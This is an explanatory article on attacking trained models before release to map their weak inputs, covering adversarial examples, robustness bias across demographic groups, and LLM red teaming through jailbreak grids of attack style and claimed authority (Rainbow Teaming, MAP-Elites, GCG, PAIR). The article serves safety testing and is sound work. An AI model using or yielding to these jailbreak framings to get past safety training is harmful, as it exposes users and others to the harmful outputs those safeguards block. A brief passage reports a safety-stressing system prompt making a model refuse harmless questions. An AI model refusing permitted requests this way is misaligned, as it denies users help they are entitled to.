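# Attacking a Trained Model Before Release to Find the Inputs Where It Is Weakest

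## How an attack before release produces a map of weak inputs

A pre-attack audit is an attack on a trained machine-learning model before its release to learn which inputs it fails on. Developers, or auditors they give access to, alter inputs until the model gives a wrong answer, and record which inputs caused errors and how easily. Grouping these records by what the inputs have in common produces a vulnerability map. Developers can use the map to direct further training, supply examples for a filter, or help decide whether to release the model. "Pre-attack audit" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers who study image and tabular models usually use the term "adversarial robustness", while those who study language models use "red teaming", which means tests in which people or programs play the attacker to find failures.

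### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a loan application "repays" or "defaults". The model receives each input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where its answer switches from one class to another. An input's boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the answer.

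The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a modified sample that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, while the model's prediction changes to one the attacker wants. The perturbation budget defines "similar" numerically, as the largest change the attack may make. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists the usual ways to measure this change, including the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two inputs, the largest change to any single feature, and the number of features changed.

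How strong an attack can be depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how each feature affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which sometimes include confidence scores and sometimes are only a label. Grey-box access is in between. A developer auditing its own model has white-box access and should normally use it, but an outside auditor can often only query the model.

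A slice is a group of inputs that share a stated property. Suppose a model is right on 873 of 900 daytime photographs and 70 of 100 taken at night. Its average accuracy of 94.3% does not show that it gets 30% of the night-time photographs wrong. A standard audit, which tests a model on unaltered data, can find this weakness if it breaks the errors down by slice, but it cannot find one that appears only when somebody alters the inputs.

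### Two correct answers, one of them fragile

For example, a classifier with a straight boundary might compute the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, with weights w = (3, 4) and offset b = −5, and answer "positive" whenever the score is above zero. Two inputs whose true label is positive, (3, 1) and (1, 1), have scores of 8 and 2. The model classifies both correctly, so its accuracy on them in a standard audit is 100%.

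*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from the exact formula for the distance between an input and a linear classifier's boundary. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is −f(x)·w / ‖w‖², and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the point (3, 1) is 8/5 = 1.6 from the boundary and (1, 1) is 2/5 = 0.4 from it. Shifting (1, 1) by (−0.24, −0.32) puts it on the boundary, and moving it slightly further in the same direction changes its classification. An attacker with a budget of 1, meaning they can move each point by at most that distance, can flip the second point but not the first. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, is therefore 50%.

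The attack shows which point is weaker only if the budget flips one and not the other. A budget of 0.3 flips neither point, and a budget of 2 flips both. The result also depends on how change is measured. If the budget limits the change to each coordinate separately, the divisor becomes 3 + 4 = 7 and the distances shrink to about 1.14 and 0.29. A budget of 1.2 then flips both points, but it flips only one if it limits straight-line distance.

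### From a frozen model to a map

An audit starts by freezing the model. Chen and Liu call a model frozen when its architecture and parameters no longer change, and they note that compression and other adjustments may still follow training. An auditor should wait for those changes, since a map drawn earlier describes a model that nobody will use. In practice, testing can start sooner. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) records that outside evaluators received an early version of the checkpoint.

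Next the auditor fixes the threat model: what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and by how much, how many attempts are allowed, and what counts as success. Success can be defined in more than one way. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers in particle physics, uses a "fooling ratio" that counts every input whose predicted label changes, including inputs the model already had wrong. Robust accuracy counts only answers that stay correct, so it can rank slices differently from the fooling ratio.

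The auditor then attacks every input in a held-out set, which is data not used in training. If the attack has a fixed budget, meaning a limit on how much it can change the input, the auditor records whether it succeeded. Otherwise the attack looks for the smallest change that works, and the auditor records the size of that change, which also gives the result for any budget. As Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness Through Robustness*, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from the input to the model's decision boundary, since the boundary can be no farther away than the change the attack made. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. On one digit classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed changes averaging 0.2 of the size of the image, while a quicker one-step attack needed changes as large as the image itself. If an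 input survives, the record should say only that it survived this particular attack.

The auditor next groups the inputs, most simply by known properties such as class or a demographic attribute, and compares success rates or distances across the groups. Nanda and colleagues call a marked difference robustness bias. An auditor can also search for the groups directly. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) attacks image classifiers through black-box queries, searching for generated images of one class that the target model assigns to another. Its program fits a statistical model that predicts how close each candidate comes to fooling the target, and corrects that model's errors with a second one. It then uses some queries near the predicted edge of the failing region and others inside it, and refits. With 650 queries per pair of classes on handwritten digits, it found 174 adversarial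 images on average, compared with 255 for a rival method called SignHunter. But SignHunter's images were tightly clustered, scoring 0.27 on a measure of even spacing against 0.63 for ATLAS-AL, which makes them less useful for mapping where the model fails.

Looking at the failures together can also suggest a cause. In one set, every stingray that the model mistook for a great white shark was shown from above in open water. Gibson and colleagues infer that the model recognizes great white sharks more by the sea around them than by the sharks themselves.

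A group that an auditor picks out because it looks weak needs checking on fresh inputs, since it may look weak by chance. If 55 slices of 50 inputs each all have a true attack success rate of 8%, more likely than not at least one will show 18% or higher by luck alone. The weakness may also be specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that exploit brittle but predictive patterns in the data, which other copies of the model also learn, from attacks that hit blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ordinary random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts returned about 86% of attacked images chosen not to work on other copies to the correct label, compared with 4.5% of standard attacked images. A weak group made up mostly of blind spots may disappear at the next retraining, even if nobody tries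 to repair it.

The last step is to choose a repair or make a release decision. Gibson and colleagues recommend using the failing examples for further tests, adversarial training or security filters. They also recommend recording the threat model, query budget, class pairs and settings so that the audit can be repeated once defences are in place. Bechtle and colleagues propose that physicists do nothing more if the fooling ratio stays within the uncertainties they already allow for, and otherwise add an uncertainty to the analysis or look for something they missed. Commercial developers tie test results to safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards adapted to each model's profile. Those ratings concern what the models can do rather than which inputs make them fail, but a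 map of weak inputs could inform a release decision in the same way.

Any repair requires a new audit with a different attack. Chen and Liu note that many defences seemed successful until adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, broke them.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack with a fixed budget is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. It relies on the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the answer of a model with parameters θ to input x moves away from the correct label y. Training lowers the loss by changing θ. The attack leaves θ alone and raises the loss by changing x:

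1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for each feature whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. Keep only the signs.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. If a feature has now moved farther from its original value than the budget ε allows, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
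5. Repeat for a set number of steps and check whether the answer has changed.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, with Π standing for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

In the linear example the loss rises as the score falls, so both signs are negative. The attack starts from the original points, with a budget of 0.5 per coordinate and a step of 0.2. The input (1, 1) moves to (0.8, 0.8), where the score is 0.6, and then to (0.6, 0.6), where the score is −0.8 and the answer is wrong. The input (3, 1) reaches (2.4, 0.4) on the third step, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (2.5, 0.5). The score there is 4.5, and further steps don't lower it.

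A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the attack may get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient attacks are unlikely to find much higher losses, but granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

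The same paper writes adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels, as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the budget allows, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked data. In practice, the program attacks each batch of training data and then updates the parameters on the attacked versions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, the resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps. With 7 steps the figure was 50.0%, so the measured accuracy depends on how many steps the attack takes. The same type of network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training,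 and any repair of this kind has to justify such a loss in accuracy.

### When the input is a prompt

Most requests to a language model have no single correct label. The attack is a prompt, typically a harmful request reworded or embedded in other text so that a model trained to refuse will comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the parts of such a test: a target system with fixed settings, a set of base prompts, a method for transforming them, and a human or machine judge that decides whether the answer meets the criteria for success. The slices in this case are types of request. The number of attempts an attacker needs is perhaps the closest equivalent to boundary distance, though not an exact one.

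A model can fail far more often on one kind of input than it does on average. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories and counted a success only if four of five judge models agreed. Against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, attacks based on persuasion succeeded on 7.63% of requests overall and on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation. Even a coarser breakdown, such as chat versus agent tasks, helps locate weaknesses. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 almost never complied with harmful requests in chat but had a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models acting as agents.

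These rates are uncertain because the judge can be wrong, a problem that image classifiers mostly avoid. Franco's five judges rated the same 6,840 attempts, and the share they called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. If attacks really succeed half the time on each of two systems, a judge with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first gives an expected rate of 0.46. The same judge, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second, gives 0.60, though it is 80% accurate on both. The same calculation applies when comparing two slices of one model's inputs.

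The counting rule can distort a map just as badly. A prompt that works on average once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so slices are comparable only if each gets the same number of attempts.

### Three ways to find the weak inputs

Attacking a model is the most laborious way to map its weak inputs, and people disagree about whether it is worth the effort. Supporters of attacking before release argue that a model's ordinary outputs do not show how close its correct answers are to failing. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) gives this argument some support, since every language and vision-language model it tested did substantially worse under adversarial evaluation, despite strong results on standard benchmarks.

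Others would start with ordinary data and look for slices with high error rates, using programs to find the slices if nobody has labelled them in advance. Most users are not attackers, and finding errors on unaltered inputs doesn't require assumptions about what an adversary might do.

It may also be possible to score vulnerability without an attack, as the formula for both distances did for the linear classifier above. For neural networks, Chen and Liu describe verification methods that prove a safe radius around an input but scale badly to large models, and estimates, such as the CLEVER score, that need less computation but come without a guarantee. If such an estimate picks out the same inputs as an attack does, the attack adds little to the map. If the inputs the model gets wrong under attack are also the ones it gets wrong in everyday use, a standard audit would have found them anyway.

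## The case for attacks on classifiers: equal accuracy can hide unequal vulnerability

Most definitions of fairness in machine learning compare a model's outputs across groups, for instance by checking whether error rates match. Nanda and colleagues argue that these comparisons are not enough when somebody can attack the model, since one group may be easier to target than another even if both have the same error rate on unaltered inputs. They built the case for attacking classifiers on this possible difference, which a standard audit can miss.

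Infinitely many decision boundaries can achieve the same accuracy on the same test data, and some pass much closer to the data than others. A toy figure in the paper shows blue and green points separated by a line. Each colour includes both round points and crosses, so shape defines two subgroups that cut across the classes. The line classifies every point of both shapes correctly. However, an attacker with a limited budget could push 70% of the round points across it, compared with 30% of the crosses. A second line also classifies every point correctly, but the same attacker could push 30% of each shape across it. The two lines get identical scores in a standard audit, so a developer would have no reason to choose the second.

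Efforts to treat groups equally can add to the problem. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites work by Tran and colleagues in which fairness interventions reduced the average distance between training inputs and the decision boundary. A group's accuracy could then improve while its inputs became easier to attack.

### Measuring the difference between groups

Nanda and colleagues write d(x) for the distance from an input x to the nearest decision boundary. For a group P and a budget τ, they define a curve:

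I_P(τ) = (number of correctly classified inputs in P with d(x) > τ) / (number of inputs in P)

At a budget of zero, the curve gives the group's accuracy. It falls as the budget grows, and if the distances are exact, its height is the group's robust accuracy against a perfect attack. Robustness bias at a given budget compares the group with everyone else, counting only inputs that the model gets right:

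RB(P, τ) = | Pr(d(x) > τ, given x in P and correct) − Pr(d(x) > τ, given x not in P and correct) |

No single budget suits every dataset. With a simple linear model, the median distance ranged from 0.06 on one dataset to 0.40 on another. Nanda and colleagues therefore also compare the whole areas under the curves:

σ(P) = (area under I_P − area under I_rest) / (area under I_rest)

A negative σ marks a group as weaker than the rest. The paper defines I_rest as a sum over the other groups' curves, but elsewhere it uses the same notation for an average. Only an average makes sense here, because a sum would make almost every group in a large set look weak.

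A small invented example shows how the measures behave. Each of three groups has five inputs:

| Group | Distances of correct inputs | Wrong answers | Accuracy | I_P(0.5) | Area under I_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 | 1 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 1.6 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.8, 1.6 | 3 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.48 |

Groups A and B have the same accuracy, but at a budget of 0.5 an attacker can flip two of A's four correct answers and none of B's. RB is |2/4 − 4/4| = 0.5, and σ for A measured against B is (0.48 − 0.96)/0.96 = −0.5. Group C's σ against B is also −0.5, although its correct inputs are on average as far from the boundary as B's, and RB between C and B at the same budget is zero. This is because σ compares areas under the curve, and each area equals the group's average distance with every wrong answer counted as zero. A low σ can therefore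 mean either that a group's inputs lie close to the boundary or that the model often misclassifies them.

### Bounds from above and below

Nobody can compute d(x) directly for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it in two ways. One was to run two attacks, DeepFool and a method by Carlini and Wagner, that search for the smallest change that alters the answer. These attacks give upper bounds on d(x). If an attack works badly on one group, its bounds will be looser for that group, which will look more robust than it is.

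The other method, randomized smoothing, gives a lower bound. A program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and combines the answers. Moving the input slightly moves all the copies slightly, so a class that wins by a wide margin will still win after any small enough move. The program uses the margin to calculate a radius within which the combined answer will, with high probability, stay the same.

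This radius applies to the smoothed classifier, a different model from the original with its own boundary, so the original model's true distance may not lie between the two estimates. Nanda and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons of the two methods.

### What the audit found

The audit covered five image datasets. Three were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes. The other two, Adience and UTKFace, contain faces, which the models sort by age. Nanda and colleagues tested five widely used networks (AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet) and several built for particular datasets. They grouped all the images by class, and also grouped the faces by gender and, in UTKFace, by race, which made 151 groups.

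On UTKFace, every network tended to be less robust for people aged 40 to 60 and people labelled Black, and more robust for those under 15 and those labelled Asian. Attacks and randomized smoothing gave similar results. For other groups, such as people aged 15 to 25 or over 60, robustness was low in some networks but not in others. After one pass through the face data, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, already showed some of these differences, while a network trained from scratch showed almost none. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the bias comes partly from the data and partly from the model, and that pretraining can introduce it.

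These results are stronger evidence that groups differ in robustness than that equal accuracy hides the difference. The networks correctly classified only 66% to 71% of UTKFace test images and 46% to 51% of Adience images, so accuracy could have varied considerably between groups. The audit mainly reports σ, which falls when accuracy falls, so the scores alone do not show that the networks classified the weaker groups as accurately as the others.

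Nanda and colleagues also caution against taking UTKFace as a model of a real application. They call predicting age from a face a flawed task with many ethical problems, and consider the dataset's race and gender categories reductive. According to *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), an algorithm assigned the labels and human annotators then checked them, so some people may be in the wrong group.

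Nanda and colleagues tried to reduce the bias through regularization, which means adding a penalty to the loss during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + α · RB(P, τ)

The number α sets the weight of the penalty. Running a full attack at every step would be slow, so the researchers estimated each input's distance to the boundary as |f(x)| / ‖∇ₓf(x)‖, which applies the formula for a linear classifier to the network's score and gradient at that input. The groups' distances became more alike in tests on three networks for CIFAR-10 and three for UTKFace. But the penalty shrinks just as much when the stronger group moves towards the boundary as when the weaker one moves away, so a narrower gap doesn't prove that the weaker group became safer. The paper presents the method as evidence that the bias can be reduced, and leaves repairs to the developers of particular applications and the people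 those applications affect.

### Is boundary distance enough?

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that an input's distance from the decision boundary is not enough to measure its vulnerability. They attacked a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, using DeepFool and projected gradient descent, and recorded each image's estimated distance and the number of steps the attack needed. Images at similar distances sometimes needed very different numbers of steps, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. They attribute this to attacks following curved paths, so that two changes of the same length can take different numbers of steps to find.

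How much this matters depends on the attacker. If the attacker has a fixed perturbation budget and unlimited time, the true distance determines whether they can flip an image's classification, however many steps it takes. Step counts matter when computing time is limited, but they also depend on settings such as the step size.

Nayak and colleagues also measure how much the model relies on fine detail, because attacks often alter the fine detail of an image. They split each image into frequency bands, from broad areas of light and colour to fine texture, and remove bands, starting with the finest, until the model's answer changes. In an adversarially trained network, the answer changed on average at band 9.44 of 32 for the most vulnerable class and at band 1.06 for the least vulnerable, so the most vulnerable class depended more on detail. That class was also easier to find without an attack,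 since its accuracy on clean images was 48.3%, compared with 92.5% for the least vulnerable class.

To combine the measures, they rescale both to run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning safer. If D is the rescaled distance and F the rescaled frequency score, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

T = 2DF / (D + F)

An image with D = 0.8 and F = 0.2 gets a T of 0.32, well below the ordinary average of 0.5, so one low value is enough to pull T down.

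Nayak and colleagues used T to choose which CIFAR-10 predictions a person should check. They report that it flagged nearly 77% of wrong predictions, about 10 percentage points more than distance alone. Only 12% to 36% of the flagged predictions were errors, depending on the network and the attack. The experiment shows that T is somewhat better than distance at finding a model's mistakes, but it does not test whether T is better at predicting which images an attacker can flip.

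### An attack on age checks

Online platforms increasingly estimate users' ages from their faces to enforce minimum ages. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested seven models that can do this, with 13 as the minimum age. A program drew stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick on photographs of children, to imitate what a child could do with a marker or cosmetics. The flip rate was the share of children correctly judged to be under 13 in the original photographs whom the model judged to be 13 or older after the change. It excludes children the model misjudged from the start, so differences in flip rate are not simply differences in accuracy.

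Models with similar accuracy differed greatly in their vulnerability to attack. On UTKFace, FairFace correctly classified 83.7% of unaltered photos of children and MiVOLO 80.4%, but drawing stubble on the faces flipped 19.0% of FairFace's correct answers and 61.0% of MiVOLO's. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a similar contrast among models that diagnose skin conditions. The model with the highest accuracy on clean images fell from 84.8% to 8.5% under a small one-step attack, while a model that was less accurate on clean images still reached 27.2% under the attack.

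Sarridis and colleagues also found that all four manipulations affected girls more than boys, and that stubble affected children labelled Indian more than other children. Their test is closer to real use than the UTKFace audit by Nanda and colleagues, though the make-up was digital and the models were not the platforms' own systems, which combine faces with other signals.

### Does easier to attack mean worse served?

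Nanda and colleagues consider unequal robustness potentially unfair because members of the weaker group are less secure against an adversary. But the harm from an error also depends on who attacks and who bears its consequences. In the age checks, the attacker is the child, and a successful attack removes a safeguard meant to protect that child. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes burglars who get into a bank vault by making a face recognition system mistake them for staff. In that case, the weakness benefits the people whose faces are easiest to alter and harms the bank.

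The kind of error matters too. In another example from Lin and colleagues, an attacker who wants to cause a crash needs a self-driving car to misread a speed-limit sign as an order to stop or slow sharply. Most other misreadings don't help the attacker. They found that models with similar accuracy and similar scores on the usual robustness measures could differ considerably in how vulnerable they were to the misreadings that do. The distance to the nearest decision boundary may be a poor measure of this vulnerability, since the class on the other side may be harmless.

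Sometimes a standard audit would already have identified the group that is easier to attack. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, attacked a speech recognizer with inaudible changes to recordings in seven English accents. On clean audio, the share of words it got wrong ranged from 19.4% for US speakers to 40.7% for Indian speakers. An attack aimed at the features that distinguish accents raised these figures to 24.5% and 56.3%, widening a gap that was already visible. Welsh and Malaysian speakers are a better example of equal accuracy hiding unequal vulnerability, because their error rates were nearly equal on clean audio (39.4% and 39.8%) but further apart under attack (46.8% and 52.6%). With only 100 recordings per accent, part of that difference may be chance.

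The same group is not always the more vulnerable one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks that make models mistake one public figure for another. The attacks succeeded at most 29% of the time in pairings that involved Black public figures, compared with 62% among White figures and 62% among South Asian ones. No racial group had more than three people, which is too few for a meaningful conclusion, according to the paper, but the result is a reason not to assume that the UTKFace pattern holds elsewhere.

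Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked classifiers that detect toxic comments and reported that vulnerability differs between the demographic groups the comments mention. However, their figures for each group measure how much accuracy the model regained on comments that had already fooled it, after they switched off two of its internal components to repair it. The figures therefore show which groups the repair helped most, not which were easiest to attack.

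### Noise can cross a nearby boundary too

Most users never face an attacker, but supporters of attack-based maps can reply that ordinary noise, such as poor lighting or a blurred lens, can also push an input across a nearby boundary. This is correct for a linear classifier. In the earlier example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the points (1, 1) and (3, 1) are 0.4 and 1.6 from the boundary. Suppose normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 shifts each coordinate independently. Only the part of the shift perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it also has a standard deviation of 0.8. The nearer point then crosses about 31% of the time and the farther one about 2%.

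Noise has to be much larger than an attack to have this effect, because most of it points in irrelevant directions. In an image of n numbers, noise with a standard deviation of s has a length of about s√n, but typically moves the image only about s towards the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the noise must be about 55 times as long as an attack that covers the same distance. If the boundary is curved, noise and attacks may also rank inputs differently, because an image can lie next to a thin sliver of the wrong class that an attack will find but random noise will nearly always miss.

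Randomized smoothing somewhat supports the reply, since its radius depends on how stable the model's answer is under noise. In the audit by Nanda and colleagues, it identified the same two weak UTKFace groups as the attacks. But the noise was artificial and differs from natural disturbances.

Dooley and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier audit, tested more realistic noise. They applied 15 types of corruption, including blur, snow and changes in brightness, to 66,662 photographs at five levels of severity. They ran the resulting five million images through three academic face detectors and commercial ones from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To isolate the effect of the noise, they compared each system's output on a corrupted photograph with its output on the original. The corruptions generally affected detection more for people who were older, looked masculine, had darker skin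 or stood in dim light.

The skin tone result is consistent with the UTKFace attacks. The gender result is the opposite of what Sarridis and colleagues found for age checks, where girls were more vulnerable, though detecting a face and judging its age are different tasks. Dooley and colleagues did not attack the detectors, so we can't tell from their results whether noise most affected the groups closest to the boundary.

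Noise alone can make error rates differ between groups that have similar rates on clean data. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports error rates for systems that check a speaker's identity, averaged over 12 models. On clean recordings, the rates were nearly equal, at 11.0% for women and 11.7% for men. With other people talking in the background, they rose to 27.0% for women and 23.6% for men, but when the background voices were louder, the gap almost disappeared, at 34.7% and 34.4%. Under strong random noise, men had the higher rate, at 18.0% compared with 15.9% for women. A developer concerned about noise would therefore learn more from testing the kinds and levels of noise that users will encounter than from an attack.

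## The case for attacks on language models: searching a grid of prompt types

A perturbation budget makes sense for a photograph because a small change to the pixels doesn't change what the picture shows. But in text, adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. An auditor therefore can't rank prompts by how much an attacker has to change them, and must instead decide which properties of a prompt the map should show.

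Success is also harder to define. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that a language model can give many answers to one prompt, so a tester has to compare distributions of responses. Attacks must also search through discrete words, where gradient methods work less well than on images. People still write better attack prompts, or jailbreaks, than the automatic methods the paper discusses, so testers are more likely to overrate a model after a weak attack with text than with images.

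### Grouping attacks after the fact

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had people write attacks on language models by hand, while Perez and colleagues had a language model write them. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) objects that human testers converge on similar patterns and that attacking models repeat themselves. A long list of successful attacks may therefore repeat the same few weaknesses many times and give no information about the types of prompt that nobody tried.

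An auditor can sort such a list into clusters of similar prompts, but the clusters depend on how a program measures similarity. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares two measures on 3,139 prompts. The first turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. The second uses a model to judge whether two prompts imply each other. The number-based measure produced groups that mostly shared a topic. The implication measure, combined with a method that links prompts in chains of near neighbours, produced a few large groups that mixed topics. An auditor who used the implication-based groups to choose training data would get very different "weak subsets" from one who used the number-based groups, even though the attacks were the same.

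### Filling a grid with MAP-Elites

The alternative is to fix the groups before the attack starts. MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, does this with a grid. The auditor chooses a few features of prompts and divides each into categories or intervals. Every combination is a cell, and a cell stores one prompt at most. The search then runs as follows:

1. Place some starting prompts in the cells that match their features.
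2. Pick a stored prompt at random.
3. Mutate it, usually by having a language model rewrite it.
4. Send the new prompt to the target model, and have a judge, usually another language model, rate how harmful the response is.
5. Find the new prompt's cell. If the cell is empty, store the prompt there. If it already holds a prompt, keep whichever got the more harmful response.
6. Go back to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

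The search compares each prompt only with others in its own cell, so one very effective attack can't displace the rest of the collection. This also keeps weaker prompts, and a small change may turn one of them into a strong attack in another cell. Researchers call this kind of search "quality-diversity" and usually report coverage, which is the share of cells that hold a prompt, and the QD-Score, which is the sum of the scores in those cells.

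### Risk category by attack style

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to language models with a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Its program departs from the basic procedure by choosing the destination cell first, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly, and then using a language model to rewrite a stored prompt to fit that category and style. It therefore does not need a classifier, which may make mistakes, to place each prompt. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also sorts prompts by risk category and attack style, but uses models to classify them.

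The other change is that the judge compares two responses and picks the more unsafe one instead of scoring each separately. Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for this. Language models agree with people more often when they compare answers than when they grade them one at a time, and scores on a fixed scale eventually reach the maximum, after which a better attack can't score higher. The judge votes several times with the order of the responses swapped, because order can influence its choice.

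After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two small models from Meta, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch instead of building on stored ones.

These rates are not comparable with Franco's. The 92% is the share of cells in which the search found a prompt that works, while Franco's rates are the share of harmful requests on which an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

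The success rate also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model. Adding Llama 2's original system prompt, which stresses safety, cut the rate from 92% to 51%, but it also made the model refuse some harmless questions. An auditor therefore has to hold the system prompt fixed along with the model.

### A finer grid of framings

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used the method with the map itself as the goal. They used a 25-by-25 grid of 625 cells. One axis measures how indirectly the prompt makes its request, from 0 for a plain question to 1 for an elaborate metaphor or hypothetical. The other measures how much authority the writer claims, from 0 for none to 1 for that of an administrator or expert. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each prompt on both.

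The search started from 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 iterations on each target. Half the mutations shifted a prompt along one of the axes. The rest paraphrased it, swapped nouns, added a short adversarial string or combined it with another prompt. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, including violence, malware, misinformation and regulated advice. The prompt's score, which Munshi and colleagues call Alignment Deviation, is the highest of the ten:

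Q(p) = max over c of JudgeScore_c(p)

They count a cell as vulnerable if its score is above 0.5, and call a connected region of such cells an attraction basin.

| Model | Filled cells | Cells above 0.5 | Mean score | Highest score | QD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (93.9%) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64.3%) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 213.2 |

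Llama-3-8B failed under nearly every combination of framings that the search reached. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, failed mainly on direct requests with little or moderate authority, and at the highest level of authority. Its weak and strong cells were often side by side. Munshi and colleagues interpret GPT-OSS-20B's weak areas as separate flaws that a developer could fix one at a time, and Llama-3-8B's widespread failures as a sign that its safety training is shallow throughout.

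The QD-Score is a poor guide to safety here because it adds up the scores of all the cells. GPT-5-Mini has no vulnerable cells, but its QD-Score is higher than GPT-OSS-20B's. Its moderate scores in 452 cells add up to more than GPT-OSS-20B's high scores in 146 cells and low scores in the rest.

The grid also leaves out what the prompt asks for. Since the score is the highest of ten, one cell can turn dark red because the model gave regulated advice, and the next because it wrote malware. The map shows a developer which framings to worry about but, unlike the Rainbow Teaming grid, not which subjects.

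### Did the grid search beat other attacks?

Munshi and colleagues ran four other methods with the same limit of 15,000 queries each and placed the prompts they found on the same grid. One method generated random prompts. GCG adds a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a request and uses the model's gradients to choose them. For models whose gradients were not available, Munshi and colleagues used a genetic search over strings instead. PAIR has a language model repeatedly revise a prompt based on the target's answers. TAP does the same in a branching tree and drops the branches that look unpromising.

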